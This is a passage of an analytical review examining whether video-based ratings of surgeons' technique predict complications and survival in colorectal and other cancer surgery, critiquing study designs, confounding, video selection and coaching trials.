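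## Video ratings and outcomes in colorectal and other cancer surgery

About one in five patients has a complication after a colectomy (removal of part of the colon), a much higher rate than after most weight-loss operations. General surgeons with very different amounts of keyhole training perform many colectomies, whereas surgeons who do weight-loss operations are usually specialists. Both differences make a link between ratings and outcomes easier to detect. Researchers can also judge cancer operations by a pathologist's examination of the removed tissue and by how long patients live, outcomes that weight-loss surgery lacks.

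### The Illinois colectomy study

The main colorectal study, led by Jonah Stulberg (2020), recruited 17 volunteer surgeons from 11 Illinois hospitals. Each submitted one video of a keyhole right hemicolectomy, which removes the right side of the colon and joins the small bowel to what remains. The surgeons chose their own videos, as Woods, Liberman and colleagues (2023) note in their meta-analysis of such studies, *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes*. At least ten peers and two colorectal surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was, after watching a sample video with suggested scores. The rating form covered the steps of the operation and general items like those of OSATS. Average scores ranged from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

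The outcomes came from the NSQIP registry for January 2014 to June 2016, before the raters scored the videos. The registry recorded 3,063 operations by the 17 surgeons in that period, including 1,120 colectomies. The researchers adjusted each surgeon's outcome rates for patients' risk and compared surgeons with scores in the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter.

| | Low (4 surgeons) | Middle (8) | High (5) |
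|---|---|---|---|
| Colectomies | 26 | 452 | 642 |
| Any complication | 20.6% | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Reoperation | 7.2% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Death or serious complication | 21.4% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| Death | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Operations of all kinds | 505 | 1,538 | 1,020 |
| Any complication, all operations | 9.4% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Reoperation, all operations | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

Higher skill scores correlated with lower complication rates after colectomy (−0.54). Each extra point on the rating scale was associated with 3.1 fewer complications per 100 operations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 5.6). Higher scores also correlated with less reoperation (−0.60), but scores did not correlate significantly with death or wound infection.

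The researchers reported an R² of 0.258 and concluded that skill accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in complications. That figure describes differences between 17 surgeons' adjusted rates, not differences between patients. If surgeons account for about 1 per cent of the variation between patients, as in the Dutch bariatric registry, skill would account for roughly 0.25 per cent of it. The estimate is also very imprecise. With 17 surgeons, the interval around a correlation of −0.54 runs from about −0.81 to −0.08, so skill could account for anything from under 1 per cent to about 66 per cent of the variation between surgeons.

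Only 12 of the 17 surgeons were the primary operator in their video. In the other five videos, the raters were probably scoring a trainee's work at least part of the time. This would normally weaken a correlation, so the reported one is more impressive if the outcome data are sound.

### Twenty-six colectomies

The four low-scoring surgeons performed only 26 of the 1,120 colectomies, or about six each in two and a half years. At a complication rate of 20.6 per cent, about five of their patients would have had complications. The confidence interval around that rate would be roughly 9 to 39 per cent if it were based on those 26 operations alone, but the published interval is 17.7 to 23.4 per cent.

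The reliability formula shows how little six operations can reveal. With the same average rate (18 per cent) and spread between surgeons (3 percentage points) as in the earlier example, the reliability for a surgeon with 6.5 colectomies, the average in the low group, is:

0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 6.5) = 0.04

For the middle group, with about 57 colectomies each, it is 0.26, and for the high group, with about 128 each, it is 0.44.

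The Illinois researchers applied shrinkage to the surgeons' rates. At a reliability of 0.04, a surgeon's own colectomies contribute only 4 per cent of the adjusted rate. If the other 96 per cent came from an average of 18 per cent, the four surgeons would have needed complications in more than 80 per cent of their colectomies to reach an adjusted rate of 20.6 per cent. If surgeons' long-run rates were twice as spread out, they would still have needed complications in about 37 per cent. Most of the information behind the low group's figure therefore probably came from outside those 26 operations.

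The steady decline in rates from low to high scorers may partly reflect how much data each group had. The 18 per cent in this calculation is the average for the 17 participants, and the statewide average for all Illinois surgeons in the model could be higher. If it were about 20 per cent, surgeons with hardly any colectomies would end up near 20 per cent by default. The high scorers' own results count for much more, so their rates could fall well below that.

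The surgeons' hospitals may also have contributed. The three-level model grouped patients by surgeon and surgeons by hospital, so the estimate for a surgeon with six colectomies depends heavily on how colleagues' patients fared. If low scorers tended to work in hospitals with more complications, their adjusted rates would be high even if their own patients did no worse than average.

The surgeons' other operations are a third possible source, and the published figures support this. Because some participants had few cases, the researchers modelled the ratio of observed to expected complications using all 43,841 operations in the collaborative's data. In each of the table's three groups, the complication rate after colectomy is about 2.2 times the rate for all operations, and the reoperation rate is about 2.1 times the rate for all operations. The two sets of rates were probably not estimated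 independently, because separate estimates from 26 colectomies and from 505 operations of all kinds would be unlikely to keep such constant ratios.

### Carry-over to other operations

The researchers call the result for all operations a spillover, because a rating from one colectomy predicted complications across a surgeon's whole practice. In Michigan, by contrast, bypass ratings had not predicted complications after sleeve gastrectomy. If the spillover is real, hospitals could learn about a surgeon's general standard from one type of operation.

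But the result for all operations can hardly count as a second finding. The correlations with skill are −0.54 for complications and −0.60 for reoperation, the same as for colectomy, and the correlations for other outcomes differ by at most 0.03. The all-operations comparison also includes the colectomies, which make up 63 per cent of the high scorers' operations and 5 per cent of the low scorers'. The researchers ran an analysis without colectomies but did not publish its figures.

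The analysis of all operations has one clear advantage, a larger sample of about 126 operations for each low-scoring surgeon. If surgeons' long-run complication rates vary by a sixth of the average, as assumed for colectomy, the reliability of their measured rates is about 0.2, compared with 0.04 for colectomy alone. The evidence that highly rated surgeons had fewer complications is therefore stronger for all operations than for colectomy alone. However, a difference between hospitals would produce the same pattern.

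### Complications that skill should and should not affect

The researchers also defined two composite outcomes in advance: complications that technique should affect, such as bleeding, leaks, burst wounds and reoperations, and complications that it should not, such as pneumonia and heart attacks. If scores predicted only the first, that would be some evidence that they reflect surgeons' skill rather than how healthy their patients were.

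Each extra rating point was associated with 3.9 fewer patients per 100 having skill-related events (0.3 to 7.5) and 1.4 fewer having skill-unrelated ones (from 5.4 fewer to 2.6 more). Only the first result was significant, which the researchers treated as support for a link with technique, but the data are also compatible with skill having the same relation to both kinds of complication. The difference between the two slopes is 2.5 patients per 100, with an interval of about −2.9 to 7.9 if the estimates are independent. They are probably correlated because they come from the same surgeons, which would narrow the interval, but the correlation would have to be very high for the interval to exclude zero.

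The skill-unrelated composite is also hard to interpret. Its average rate after colectomy was 23.6 per cent, higher than the 18.0 per cent for any complication, even though the methods describe it as the "any complication" outcome without the skill-related events. It must include other events, some of which may depend on technique.

### Survival after colon cancer surgery

*Association Between Surgical Technical Skill and Long-term Survival for Colon Cancer* (Brajcich, Stulberg and colleagues, 2020) used ratings from the same Illinois programme to examine whether surgeons' skill predicts how long patients live. *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) reports that 15 surgeons performed keyhole colectomies on 609 patients. Five years later, 79 per cent of patients treated by the highest-scoring third of surgeons were alive, compared with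 55 per cent for the middle third and 60 per cent for the lowest.

After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the hazard ratio between the high and low groups was 0.31 (0.18 to 0.54), meaning that at any given time the high scorers' patients were dying at about a third of the rate of the low scorers' patients. The difference remained when the researchers excluded deaths within 90 days of surgery, so fatal complications do not explain it. Among patients with stage II cancer, which has grown through the bowel wall but not reached the lymph nodes, the hazard ratio was 0.14.

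These effects are too large to attribute to technique with any confidence. Skilled surgeons might improve survival by removing the cancer and its lymph nodes more completely, but the number of nodes examined did not differ significantly after adjustment. Brajcich and colleagues also suggest that avoiding complications may help patients stay well nourished and active. Neither seems enough to explain a death rate lower by two-thirds, let alone six-sevenths. Brajcich and colleagues acknowledge that skill scores may reflect how many operations a surgeon does or how well the surgeon follows treatment guidelines. The high scorers did 364 of the 609 operations. If each third had the same number of surgeons, that is about 73 each, against 20 each for the low scorers.

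The results also depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. Survival of 79 and 60 per cent corresponds to an unadjusted hazard ratio of about 0.46, so adjustment made the high scorers' advantage much larger. Adjustment apparently reversed the result for the middle group. A smaller share of their patients than of the low scorers' patients survived five years, but their adjusted hazard ratio, excluding early deaths, was 0.56 in their favour (0.29 to 1.06). With about five surgeons in each group, a few unusual hospitals or patients could produce such a change.

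The researchers also examined 307 open operations, and patients of the high-scoring surgeons again lived longer (hazard ratio 0.41). A rating of keyhole technique may capture abilities that are also useful in open surgery. But differences between hospitals, or in who received chemotherapy, would also affect survival after both kinds of operation. The Cancer Letter's headline, *Colon cancer surgery performed by highly skilled surgeons improves long-term survival* (2020), presents the association as causal, which the study cannot establish.

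### Rectal cancer and the quality of the specimen

In rectal cancer surgery, researchers can see more directly whether technique affected the treatment of the cancer. The rectum is surrounded by the mesorectum, a fatty envelope that contains lymph nodes. In a total mesorectal excision, the surgeon removes the rectum and mesorectum together by cutting along the layer just outside the mesorectum. Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025), in *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*, credit this method with fewer local recurrences and better survival. A pathologist can grade the removed tissue by whether the surgeon stayed in that layer.

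Boal's group built on work by Curtis and colleagues, who analysed 176 recordings from two randomized trials in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. All 34 surgeons had already passed the trials' entry requirements. One trained researcher watched 385 hours of unedited video and scored the dissection from 12 to 48 on retraction, execution, errors and the quality of the end result. A second assessor's scores agreed closely with the first's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89.

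*Application of intraoperative quality assurance to laparoscopic total mesorectal excision surgery*, a thesis on the same work, reports that the highest-scoring quarter of surgeons stayed in the correct layer in 93 per cent of operations, the middle half in 89 per cent and the lowest-scoring quarter in 59 per cent. The pathologists did not know the scores, so this is good evidence that the ratings reflect something real about the operation. But it checks the score more than it shows that the score predicts a later event, because one of the items rates the state of the dissection that the pathologist then examines.

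Complications followed a different pattern, affecting 23 per cent of the top quarter's patients within 30 days, 55 per cent of the middle half's and 50 per cent of the bottom quarter's. The difference between the top and bottom quarters was statistically significant, but surgeons in the middle did no better than those at the bottom. A hospital using these scores to find surgeons with many complications would therefore gain little by concentrating on the lowest quarter.

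The top and bottom groups had only about 30 patients each, so even if those patients were independent, the interval around the difference in complication rates would run from about 3 to 50 percentage points. The thesis gives the bottom group's rate as 48 per cent and the journal article gives it as 50, a difference that changing the denominator by one patient would produce. The researchers found no difference in recurrence or survival after a median of 2.9 years. But only 4 per cent of patients had a recurrence in or near the original site, so this result is weak evidence for or against the large survival differences reported from Illinois.

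### Other cancer operations

The English evidence comes from Lapco, the national training programme for keyhole bowel surgery. According to *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, self-taught surgeons took about 150 to 200 cases to become proficient, and Lapco offered them mentors. Mackenzie and colleagues (2015) studied 85 Lapco surgeons and 171 operations between 2009 and 2013. Woods and colleagues report that two raters scored the videos with a competency assessment tool, and that the outcomes included leaks, bleeding, wound infections, and heart and lung complications.

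This study has far more surgeons than the one from Illinois, but only about two operations from each. If the outcomes came from the same operations as the videos, as seems likely from these numbers, the surgeons may have known how their patients had done when they chose which videos to submit. Woods and colleagues list it among the studies that found a significant link between skill and at least one outcome. Its surgeons were still learning the technique, so they probably differed more in skill than established keyhole surgeons would, which makes a link easier to find.

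The studies of stomach and pancreas surgery instead used a video of each patient's operation. *Technical Performance as a Predictor of Clinical Outcomes in Laparoscopic Gastric Cancer*, by Fecso and colleagues (2019), covered 61 patients in Toronto, of whom 29.5 per cent had complications. Patients whose operations scored 29 or below on OSATS had 6.5 times the odds of a major complication, after adjustment for other illnesses and the type of operation. The study had only three surgeons and one rater.

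At most 18 patients in the stomach study had any complication, and fewer can have had a major one, so the odds ratio is very uncertain. The odds ratio would also be too high if the researchers chose the cut-off of 29 because it separated good and bad outcomes in the same data. With three surgeons, the study cannot show whether a surgeon's average score predicts that surgeon's complication rate. It is better evidence that a poorly performed operation is more likely to be followed by complications.

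Hogg and colleagues (2016) studied 133 robotic operations to remove the head of the pancreas in Pittsburgh. Two specialist surgeons scored the operations on a modified OSATS. Lower scores predicted pancreatic fistulas, which are leaks of digestive juice that often come from the join between pancreas and bowel. This held even after adjustment for patients' characteristics, which is important because a soft pancreas is hard to stitch and also prone to leak. Without the adjustment, difficult anatomy could lower the score and cause the leak even if the surgeon did everything well.

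### Newer cohorts

Boal and colleagues recorded 30 robotic rectal cancer operations at British hospitals, involving seven senior surgeons and three supervised trainees. Scoring general robotic skill and logging errors took raters a median of almost six hours per video. Excluding needles left out of view and clashes between instruments, they found 538 errors, of which only three were major and had consequences.

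Those major errors were significantly associated with complications (P = 0.031), but they occurred in only three operations, one in each. Ten of the 30 patients had a complication within 30 days. All three patients with a major error would be among those ten by chance in about 3 per cent of studies, so the P value is close to the smallest that three such operations could give. The researchers also tested several other measures of error, so the association is weak evidence. They describe the work as a feasibility study and call for larger datasets.

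The study is more informative about how consistently raters log errors. In the 11 videos that two people annotated, median agreement on individual errors rose from 35 per cent before the raters discussed their standards to 90 per cent afterwards. Many of the initial differences arose because one rater had missed an error, which is understandable after several hours of video.

Japan's society for endoscopic surgery has certified surgeons since 2004, and applicants submit an operative video for scoring. *Evaluation of the advantage of surgeons certified by the endoscopic surgical skill qualification system* used data from a study of 3,188 rectal cancer patients to compare operations in which a certified surgeon took part with matched operations without one. Complications were significantly less frequent when a certified surgeon took part.

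However, the certified surgeon could be an assistant or adviser rather than the operator, so the comparison does not isolate the operator's skill. Hospitals with certified surgeons may also have better teams and aftercare. The result is better evidence for having a certified surgeon in the room than for the accuracy of the video score.

These positive findings also need to be weighed against the null result that Favazza and colleagues reported in complex robotic surgery. The narrow range of scores in that study may explain the difference, but many hospitals that assess established surgeons would also see a narrow range.

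### What the reviews add

Early reviews made the evidence look stronger than it was. Fecso, Szasz and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Technical Performance on Patient Outcomes in Surgery*, found that better technical performance was associated with better outcomes in 21 of 24 studies. But only one of those studies used a validated tool to rate practising surgeons from video. Most of the others judged performance indirectly, for example from postoperative scans or the removed tissue. A poor scan is already a poor result, so its association with later problems is weak evidence that ratings of the surgeon's technique would predict them.

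*The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes* (2022), the journal version of Balvardi's review, was stricter and included 11 studies. Better performance was associated with fewer complications in six of the seven studies that measured them, fewer reoperations in three of four, and fewer readmissions in one of four. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool their results. Five of the eight studies of short-term outcomes had a high risk of bias.

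Counting positive studies in this way gives small studies as much weight as large ones, and the count can depend on which analysis the reviewers use. The Illinois study counted as negative for readmissions, presumably because the low and high groups did not differ significantly, but its scores did correlate significantly with readmissions (−0.49, P = 0.04). Evidence on lymph nodes was also mixed. One study of colon cancer found 18 nodes with better performance and 13 with worse, while two others found no association.

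Woods and colleagues combined results from seven studies with 17,932 operations. Across six of them, better performance was associated with lower odds of an adverse outcome (pooled odds ratio 0.37, 0.21 to 0.66). The adverse outcomes included any complication in some studies, pancreatic fistula in another, and incontinence after prostate removal in another. Some odds ratios compared the top and bottom quarters of surgeons, while others compared better and worse operations. The pooled figure therefore averages several different quantities, and it does not estimate how much a hospital's complication rate would fall if its surgeons improved.

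Their interval for bleeding is far narrower, and it seems too narrow for the data. Two studies gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.66, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.68. By the usual method, an interval that narrow would require about 15,000 cases of bleeding in each group. All seven studies together had fewer than 18,000 operations, and most of those patients did not bleed.

The likely cause is the Knapp-Hartung method, which Woods and colleagues used to calculate intervals. It estimates uncertainty from how much the studies disagree:

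standard error² = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ÷ ((k − 1) × Σ wᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the logarithm of each study's odds ratio, ȳ is their weighted average, wᵢ is the weight of each study, and k is the number of studies. Disagreement between studies is a good guide to uncertainty when there are many of them, but two studies may agree by chance, and the standard error then shrinks almost to zero even if they had few patients.

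Two equally weighted studies with odds ratios of 0.664 and 0.666 would give an interval from 0.65 to 0.68, the same as the published one. Odds ratios of 0.60 and 0.73, which still agree fairly closely, would give an interval from about 0.19 to 2.3. A more realistic interval would take account of the number of patients who bled. For example, if 50 of the high scorers' patients bled and 75 did in an equally large group of low scorers' patients, the interval would be about 0.46 to 0.94. The pooled results for bowel obstruction (0.30 to 0.35) and medical complications (0.19 to 0.27) probably have the same problem, because they also come from two studies that agreed almost perfectly. The interval for reoperation, which comes from three studies, is more believable at 0.23 to 0.83.

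The meta-analysis is also not fully independent of the original research, because Stulberg is one of its authors. Woods works for the surgical video company Caresyntax, which paid for the meta-analysis. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the Michigan bypass study, by far the largest, dominates many of the results. Pooling the studies would not correct any overestimates in them.

Even if the odds ratio of 0.37 is accurate, it is an average over studies that differed considerably. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new setting would probably lie, is about 0.07 to 2, based on the published variation between studies. A new study of another operation could therefore find a very strong link or none at all, so a hospital that wants to use ratings for its surgeons would need evidence from the operation it plans to assess.

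## Ruling out case mix, volume and video selection

Pooling the studies that link video ratings to complications cannot remove the weaknesses they share. High-scoring surgeons may have easier patients, more practice or better colleagues, and surgeons who agree to send a video may differ from those who refuse. Some of these differences make the effect of skill look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller.

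### Difficult patients

A soft pancreas, scar tissue or a badly inflamed gallbladder can lower the rating and raise the risk of a complication, whoever operates. Suppose half the operations done by equally skilled surgeons are difficult. Raters give the difficult operations a 3 and the easy ones a 4, and complications follow 30 per cent of the difficult operations and 10 per cent of the easy ones. The low-rated operations then have 3.9 times the odds of a complication, although differences in skill did not cause this.

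Risk adjustment removes this bias only for recorded features. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a Michigan study of operations to remove part of a kidney, cites evidence that body mass index, age and the complexity of the kidney affect operating time and major complications. Registries routinely include body mass index and age, but someone has to grade the complexity from a scan.

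Case mix can also hide an effect of skill. If colleagues refer their hardest patients to the best surgeons, those surgeons' complication rates rise and the link between skill scores and complications looks weaker.

If the same surgeon scores lower on difficult patients than on easy ones, the scores partly measure the patient. One remedy is to have a separate person grade the difficulty from the first minutes of the video, before the surgeon has changed anything. Another is to leave out difficult patients. *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) excluded gallbladders above a certain grade of inflammation, though a result from easy patients may not hold for difficult ones. The best remedy is to assign patients to surgeons by chance, as an on-call rota roughly does in emergencies.

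Where none of this is possible, a formula called the E-value gives the strength that a hidden factor would need to explain away a result:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Here RR is the ratio between the two groups' complication rates. The Michigan bypass study's ratio of about 2.8 gives an E-value of 5. A hidden feature could explain the whole difference if it was five times as common among the low scorers' patients and made a complication five times as likely. If it was weaker in one respect, it would have to be stronger in the other. The Illinois colectomy ratio of 1.3 gives an E-value of only 2, and a few unrecorded differences between patients could plausibly add up to that. These E-values depend on the ratios being accurate, so if the Michigan estimate is too high, a weaker hidden feature would be enough to explain that difference too.

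### Practice and volume

Surgeons with high scores usually operate more often. The top-rated Michigan surgeons did about three times as many bypasses a year as the bottom-rated ones, and the high scorers in Illinois did about twenty times as many colectomies per surgeon as the low scorers. Whether an analyst should adjust for volume depends on how volume and skill affect each other.

Performing more operations may improve a surgeon's technical skill and, separately, the surgeon's choice of patients and the operating team's routine. In that case volume is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the skill score and patient outcomes. Without adjustment for volume, the estimated effect of skill includes the benefits of better patient selection and a better team. Adjusting for volume removes those benefits and leaves the effect of technical skill.

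But skill can also increase volume, because a surgeon with a good reputation attracts referrals. The extra operations give the team more practice, which helps later patients. That benefit results from the surgeon's skill, so adjusting for volume removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

*Supervised training in laparoscopic colorectal surgery*, a thesis on the English national training programme, supports a simpler account. Surgeons needed around 30 supervised cases to become proficient. According to the thesis, those with more training cases scored higher in the final assessment of their technique, which in turn led to better clinical outcomes. If practice helped patients only by improving technique, volume would not bias the result, and adjusting for it would only make the estimate less precise.

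Timing helps to separate these accounts. Operations in the years before the video are more likely to be a cause of the score, and operations after it are more likely to be a consequence. Researchers can report results with and without adjustment for earlier volume, but few studies have enough surgeons for the comparison to settle much. The correlation between scores and complications after adjustment for volume is:

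adjusted correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Suppose the correlation is −0.5 between skill scores and complications, 0.6 between scores and volume, and −0.5 between volume and complications. Adjusting for volume reduces the correlation between scores and complications to −0.29. With 20 surgeons, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.19, so the data would be consistent with either a strong effect of skill or no effect.

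Adjustment works even less well if all the low scorers operate rarely and all the high scorers operate often, because the model then has to extrapolate outcomes for busy surgeons with low scores. It's better to recruit surgeons with similar caseloads and different scores. A hospital that only wants a forecast has an easier task, because it already knows each surgeon's volume and only needs to find out whether adding the score improves the prediction.

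### Hospitals and their teams

A patient with a leaking bowel join is more likely to survive if nurses notice the first signs and the hospital has a scanner and an intensive care bed free. If skilled surgeons tend to work in hospitals that rescue patients well, the hospital's care will reduce deaths among their patients regardless of the surgeons' technique.

Rescue starts after a complication, so it can explain a difference in deaths but not in the number of complications. In Illinois, scores predicted complications but not deaths, the opposite of what better rescue would produce, although deaths were too rare for a firm conclusion. Infection control and anaesthesia do affect the number of complications. They would make the effect of skill look larger if good surgeons gather in good hospitals, and smaller if less experienced surgeons start their careers in the best-equipped ones.

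Comparing surgeons within the same hospital removes most of this bias, but the Illinois study had 17 surgeons from 11 hospitals, which allows only six independent comparisons between colleagues. A new study could recruit several surgeons at each of a few hospitals. If a surgeon who works at two hospitals has more complications at one of them, with similar patients at both, the hospital probably matters.

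### Who volunteers and which video they send

In the studies Balvardi reviewed that reported participation rates, between 32 and 100 per cent of invited surgeons took part. The Illinois researchers acknowledged that their volunteers might be surgeons with above-average skill or weaker ones who wanted feedback. Depending on who volunteers, the measured correlation between skill and outcomes could be weaker or stronger than the true one. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and correlate at −0.3 with complication rates among all surgeons. The expected correlation weakens to −0.19 if only the better-scoring half volunteers, and strengthens to −0.39 if only the top and bottom quarters do.

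In both cases the change in complications per rating point stays the same, so it is safer to compare between studies than a correlation. It becomes unreliable if surgeons volunteer because their results are good. The low-skilled surgeons who take part then have unusually few complications, which weakens the measured link between skill and complications. A registry allows a partial check because it holds the complication rates of the surgeons who refused.

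Most of the surgeons who do take part will probably send one of their better videos. This need not hide part of the link between scores and outcomes, although Balvardi's review assumes it does. If everyone sent the best of five recordings, all the scores would rise by a similar amount and the ranking would change little. The link weakens if less skilled surgeons choose more carefully or have more variable work, because their best video may then look like a good surgeon's ordinary one. It also weakens if the best videos all score near the top of the scale.

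Letting surgeons choose which video to submit can also strengthen the link between scores and outcomes, if surgeons with better results have more recordings to choose from. In the earlier invented ratings, one surgeon's video scores have a standard deviation of 0.55 points. The best of 20 videos would then score on average about one point above the surgeon's average (1.87 × 0.55), while a surgeon with only one recording would get no advantage. Busy surgeons would therefore score higher without being any better. This could have happened in Illinois, where the low scorers did very few colectomies and nine of the 17 surgeons had never recorded their keyhole operations before. Scores there were less spread out than in the invented example, so the advantage would be smaller than a point.

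A study can avoid bias from video selection by recording every operation over a fixed period and rating a random sample of the videos. If this is too expensive for the whole study, the team can collect two videos from some of the surgeons, one that the surgeon chooses and one drawn at random, and see how much the surgeons' ranking changes.

Researchers should also account for missing recordings. Wu and colleagues accepted a video only if it was complete, the operation was keyhole throughout and no senior surgeon had taken over. This rule makes scoring fairer, but in a study of outcomes it would discard many of the worst operations.

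### One video per surgeon or one per patient

The two designs in Balvardi's review, one video per surgeon (five studies) and one per patient (six), are vulnerable to different biases.

| | One video per surgeon | One video per patient |
|---|---|---|
| What the score describes | The surgeon's usual standard, from one sample | The operation that the patient had |
| A difficult patient on the video | Mostly makes the score less reliable | Exaggerates the link |
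| Choice of video | Can exaggerate or hide the link | Matters if some recordings are missing |
| Volume and hospital | Can produce a link without any effect of skill | Largely cancel out between operations by the same surgeon |

A study with several videos per surgeon and an outcome for each filmed patient can compare surgeons with each other and also compare operations by the same surgeon. The analyst replaces each video's score with two numbers, the surgeon's average score and the video's difference from that average, and uses both to predict complications. A surgeon's volume and hospital can bias the result for the average but hardly affect the result for the difference. Difficult patients can still bias the result for the difference. If a one-point increase in either number is associated with a similar reduction in complications, confounding is a less likely explanation, because two unrelated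 biases would have to be about the same size.

The designs also differ in how much information their patients provide. All the registry patients of one surgeon share the same video score, so the thousandth patient adds much less than the tenth. The number of independent patients that would give the same precision is:

effective number = total patients ÷ (1 + (patients per surgeon − 1) × ICC)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) here is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between surgeons. If it is 0.01, 10,000 patients under 20 surgeons provide about as much information as 1,670 independent patients. Doubling the number of patients raises that effective sample size only to about 1,820, and it can never exceed 2,000 without more surgeons. Extra patients also don't even out differences in the surgeons' hospitals and caseloads, which can easily arise by chance in a group of 20.

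The same problem arises when researchers compare whole regions. *High-Intensity vs Low-Intensity Knowledge Translation Interventions for Surgeons* (Simunovic, Urbach and colleagues, 2021) used eleven years of data on rectal cancer surgery in Ontario, but surgeons in only two of the 14 regions were offered the intensive programme of workshops and feedback. If one of those two regions had opened a better cancer centre in the same years, researchers could not have separated its effect from the programme's, even with data on thousands of patients.

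### Outcomes that skill should not affect

A negative-control outcome is one that hidden differences between patients or hospitals can affect but technique cannot. If skill scores predict such an outcome, something other than technique must explain the link.

Good negative controls are hard to find among complications. The Illinois composite of events meant to be unrelated to skill included sepsis, kidney failure and long periods on a ventilator. All three can follow a leak where the bowel was joined, so even a clear link between the composite and skill scores would not have proved confounding.

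Hospital admissions in the year before the operation are a useful control, because poor health can affect them but the surgeon's technique cannot. If patients of high-scoring surgeons had fewer of these admissions after the usual risk adjustment, those patients were probably healthier in ways the adjustment missed. To test for hospital effects, researchers can check whether a surgeon's score predicts complications among the patients of colleagues at the same hospital. If it does, either the hospital's care contributes to the link between skill scores and outcomes, or skilled surgeons tend to work together.

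Researchers can also test whether a score is linked to an outcome it should not affect. In the Michigan kidney study, for example, how well a surgeon frees the kidney from neighbouring organs may not directly affect whether cancer remains at the cut edge. The researchers suggest that links between such scores and outcomes reflect a surgeon's general skill. Easier patients or a better hospital would also produce these links, so they are weak evidence that the particular step matters.

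### Whether coaching reduces complications

The most direct test is to raise surgeons' skill and see whether their patients do better. One way to do this is coaching, in which a colleague reviews a surgeon's recordings with them and suggests changes. If researchers assign coaches at random, volume, hospital and case mix should differ only by chance between coached and uncoached surgeons. The researchers need to measure skill as well as complications so that, if complications stay the same, they can tell whether coaching failed to improve skill or improved it without helping patients.

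Few programmes for practising surgeons have come close to this design. *A Statewide Surgical Coaching Program Provides Opportunity for Continuous Professional Development* (Greenberg, Ghousseini and colleagues, 2018) describes a Wisconsin programme that trained peer-nominated surgeons as coaches and paired them with other surgeons. The participants were satisfied, but the researchers left the programme's effect on practice and patients for later study.

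The Illinois collaborative offered video coaching for keyhole colectomy, and its researchers evaluated the programme with two focus groups and 15 interviews. They wrote in their 2020 article on skill and complications that they were collecting new skill scores to compare with the old ones. Even if complications have fallen since, it will be hard to attribute the fall to the coaching, because the collaborative introduced 21 components to improve surgical care across the state (Bilimoria, McGee and colleagues, 2023, *Development of the Illinois Surgical Quality Improvement Collaborative (ISQIC)*).

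Michigan's coaching programme provides the best evidence on complications. It ran from October 2015 to February 2018, with the state's 15 top-performing bariatric surgeons as coaches. Researchers compared complications before and after it began for coaches, participants and non-participants, allowing for existing trends. The relative risk, where 1 means no change, was 0.91 for participants (95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.17), 0.99 for coaches and 1.15 for non-participants. None of these changes was statistically significant.

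This is weak evidence that coaching fails. Dividing the participants' figure by the non-participants' gives 0.79, with an interval from about 0.53 to 1.18 if the two estimates are independent. If the Michigan bypass study estimated the effect of skill correctly, raising participants' skill by half a standard deviation would have reduced their odds of complications by about 20 per cent, and the programme was too small to detect that reliably. Participants' operations became 14 minutes shorter on average, while the other two groups' times hardly changed, and many participants described changes to their technique. The evaluation covered complications, operating times and interviews, so it cannot show whether video raters would have noticed an improvement.

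In an Ontario trial, the Quality Initiative in Rectal Cancer, researchers randomly assigned eight hospitals to a broader programme and eight to continue as usual. Surgeons in the first group could attend workshops, receive feedback on their results and invite an expert to help with an operation and demonstrate the technique. Seventy per cent of these surgeons had at least one demonstration. Rates of permanent colostomy, in which the bowel empties through the abdominal wall for life, were similar in the two groups (39 and 41 per cent), as were rates of cancer recurrence in the pelvis (7 and 6 per cent).

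The odds ratio for colostomy was 0.97, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.48. If the analysts had treated the 1,015 patients as independent, the interval would have been about 0.75 to 1.25, making the result look more conclusive than it was. The trial also had little chance of showing fewer recurrences, because the researchers had planned it to detect a fall from 20 to 8 per cent and the rate in the control hospitals was already 6 per cent. They had no validated way to measure the quality of the surgery, so they could not tell whether the programme had changed it.

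The Ontario results still show how weaker evidence can mislead. In interviews, the surgeons in the programme all said that their rectal surgery had improved. An earlier pilot study had found that outcomes improved greatly after the programme among surgeons who took part, but not among those who did not. The randomized trial did not confirm the surgeons' reports or the pilot finding. The surgeons also seem to have sought help with harder patients, since the typical tumour was 6 centimetres from the anus in patients whose surgeon had a demonstration and 10 centimetres in the others. Comparing surgeons who used the programme with those who did not would therefore have confused its effect with case mix.

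Randomized trials of video coaching have mostly measured performance. *Video Killed the Radio Star* (Anderson, Gillanders and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis mainly of trainees, combined 15 such trials, with 382 participants in total, and compared performance scores. Wu and colleagues also recorded mistakes during real operations. They randomly assigned novice surgeons, most of them residents, to coaching based on automated video reports or to studying alone. Eighteen of the surgeons completed five gallbladder removals each.

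By the fifth operation, the coached surgeons' median rating had risen from 31 to 40 and the others' from 34 to 38. Seven of the nine coached surgeons reached an adequate critical view of safety, compared with one of the nine others. But the coached group had 15 adverse events during those operations, mostly bleeding, and the other group had 16. The coaching taught the surgeons to do what the reports measured, but nine final operations in each group were too few to show whether coaching made them safer.

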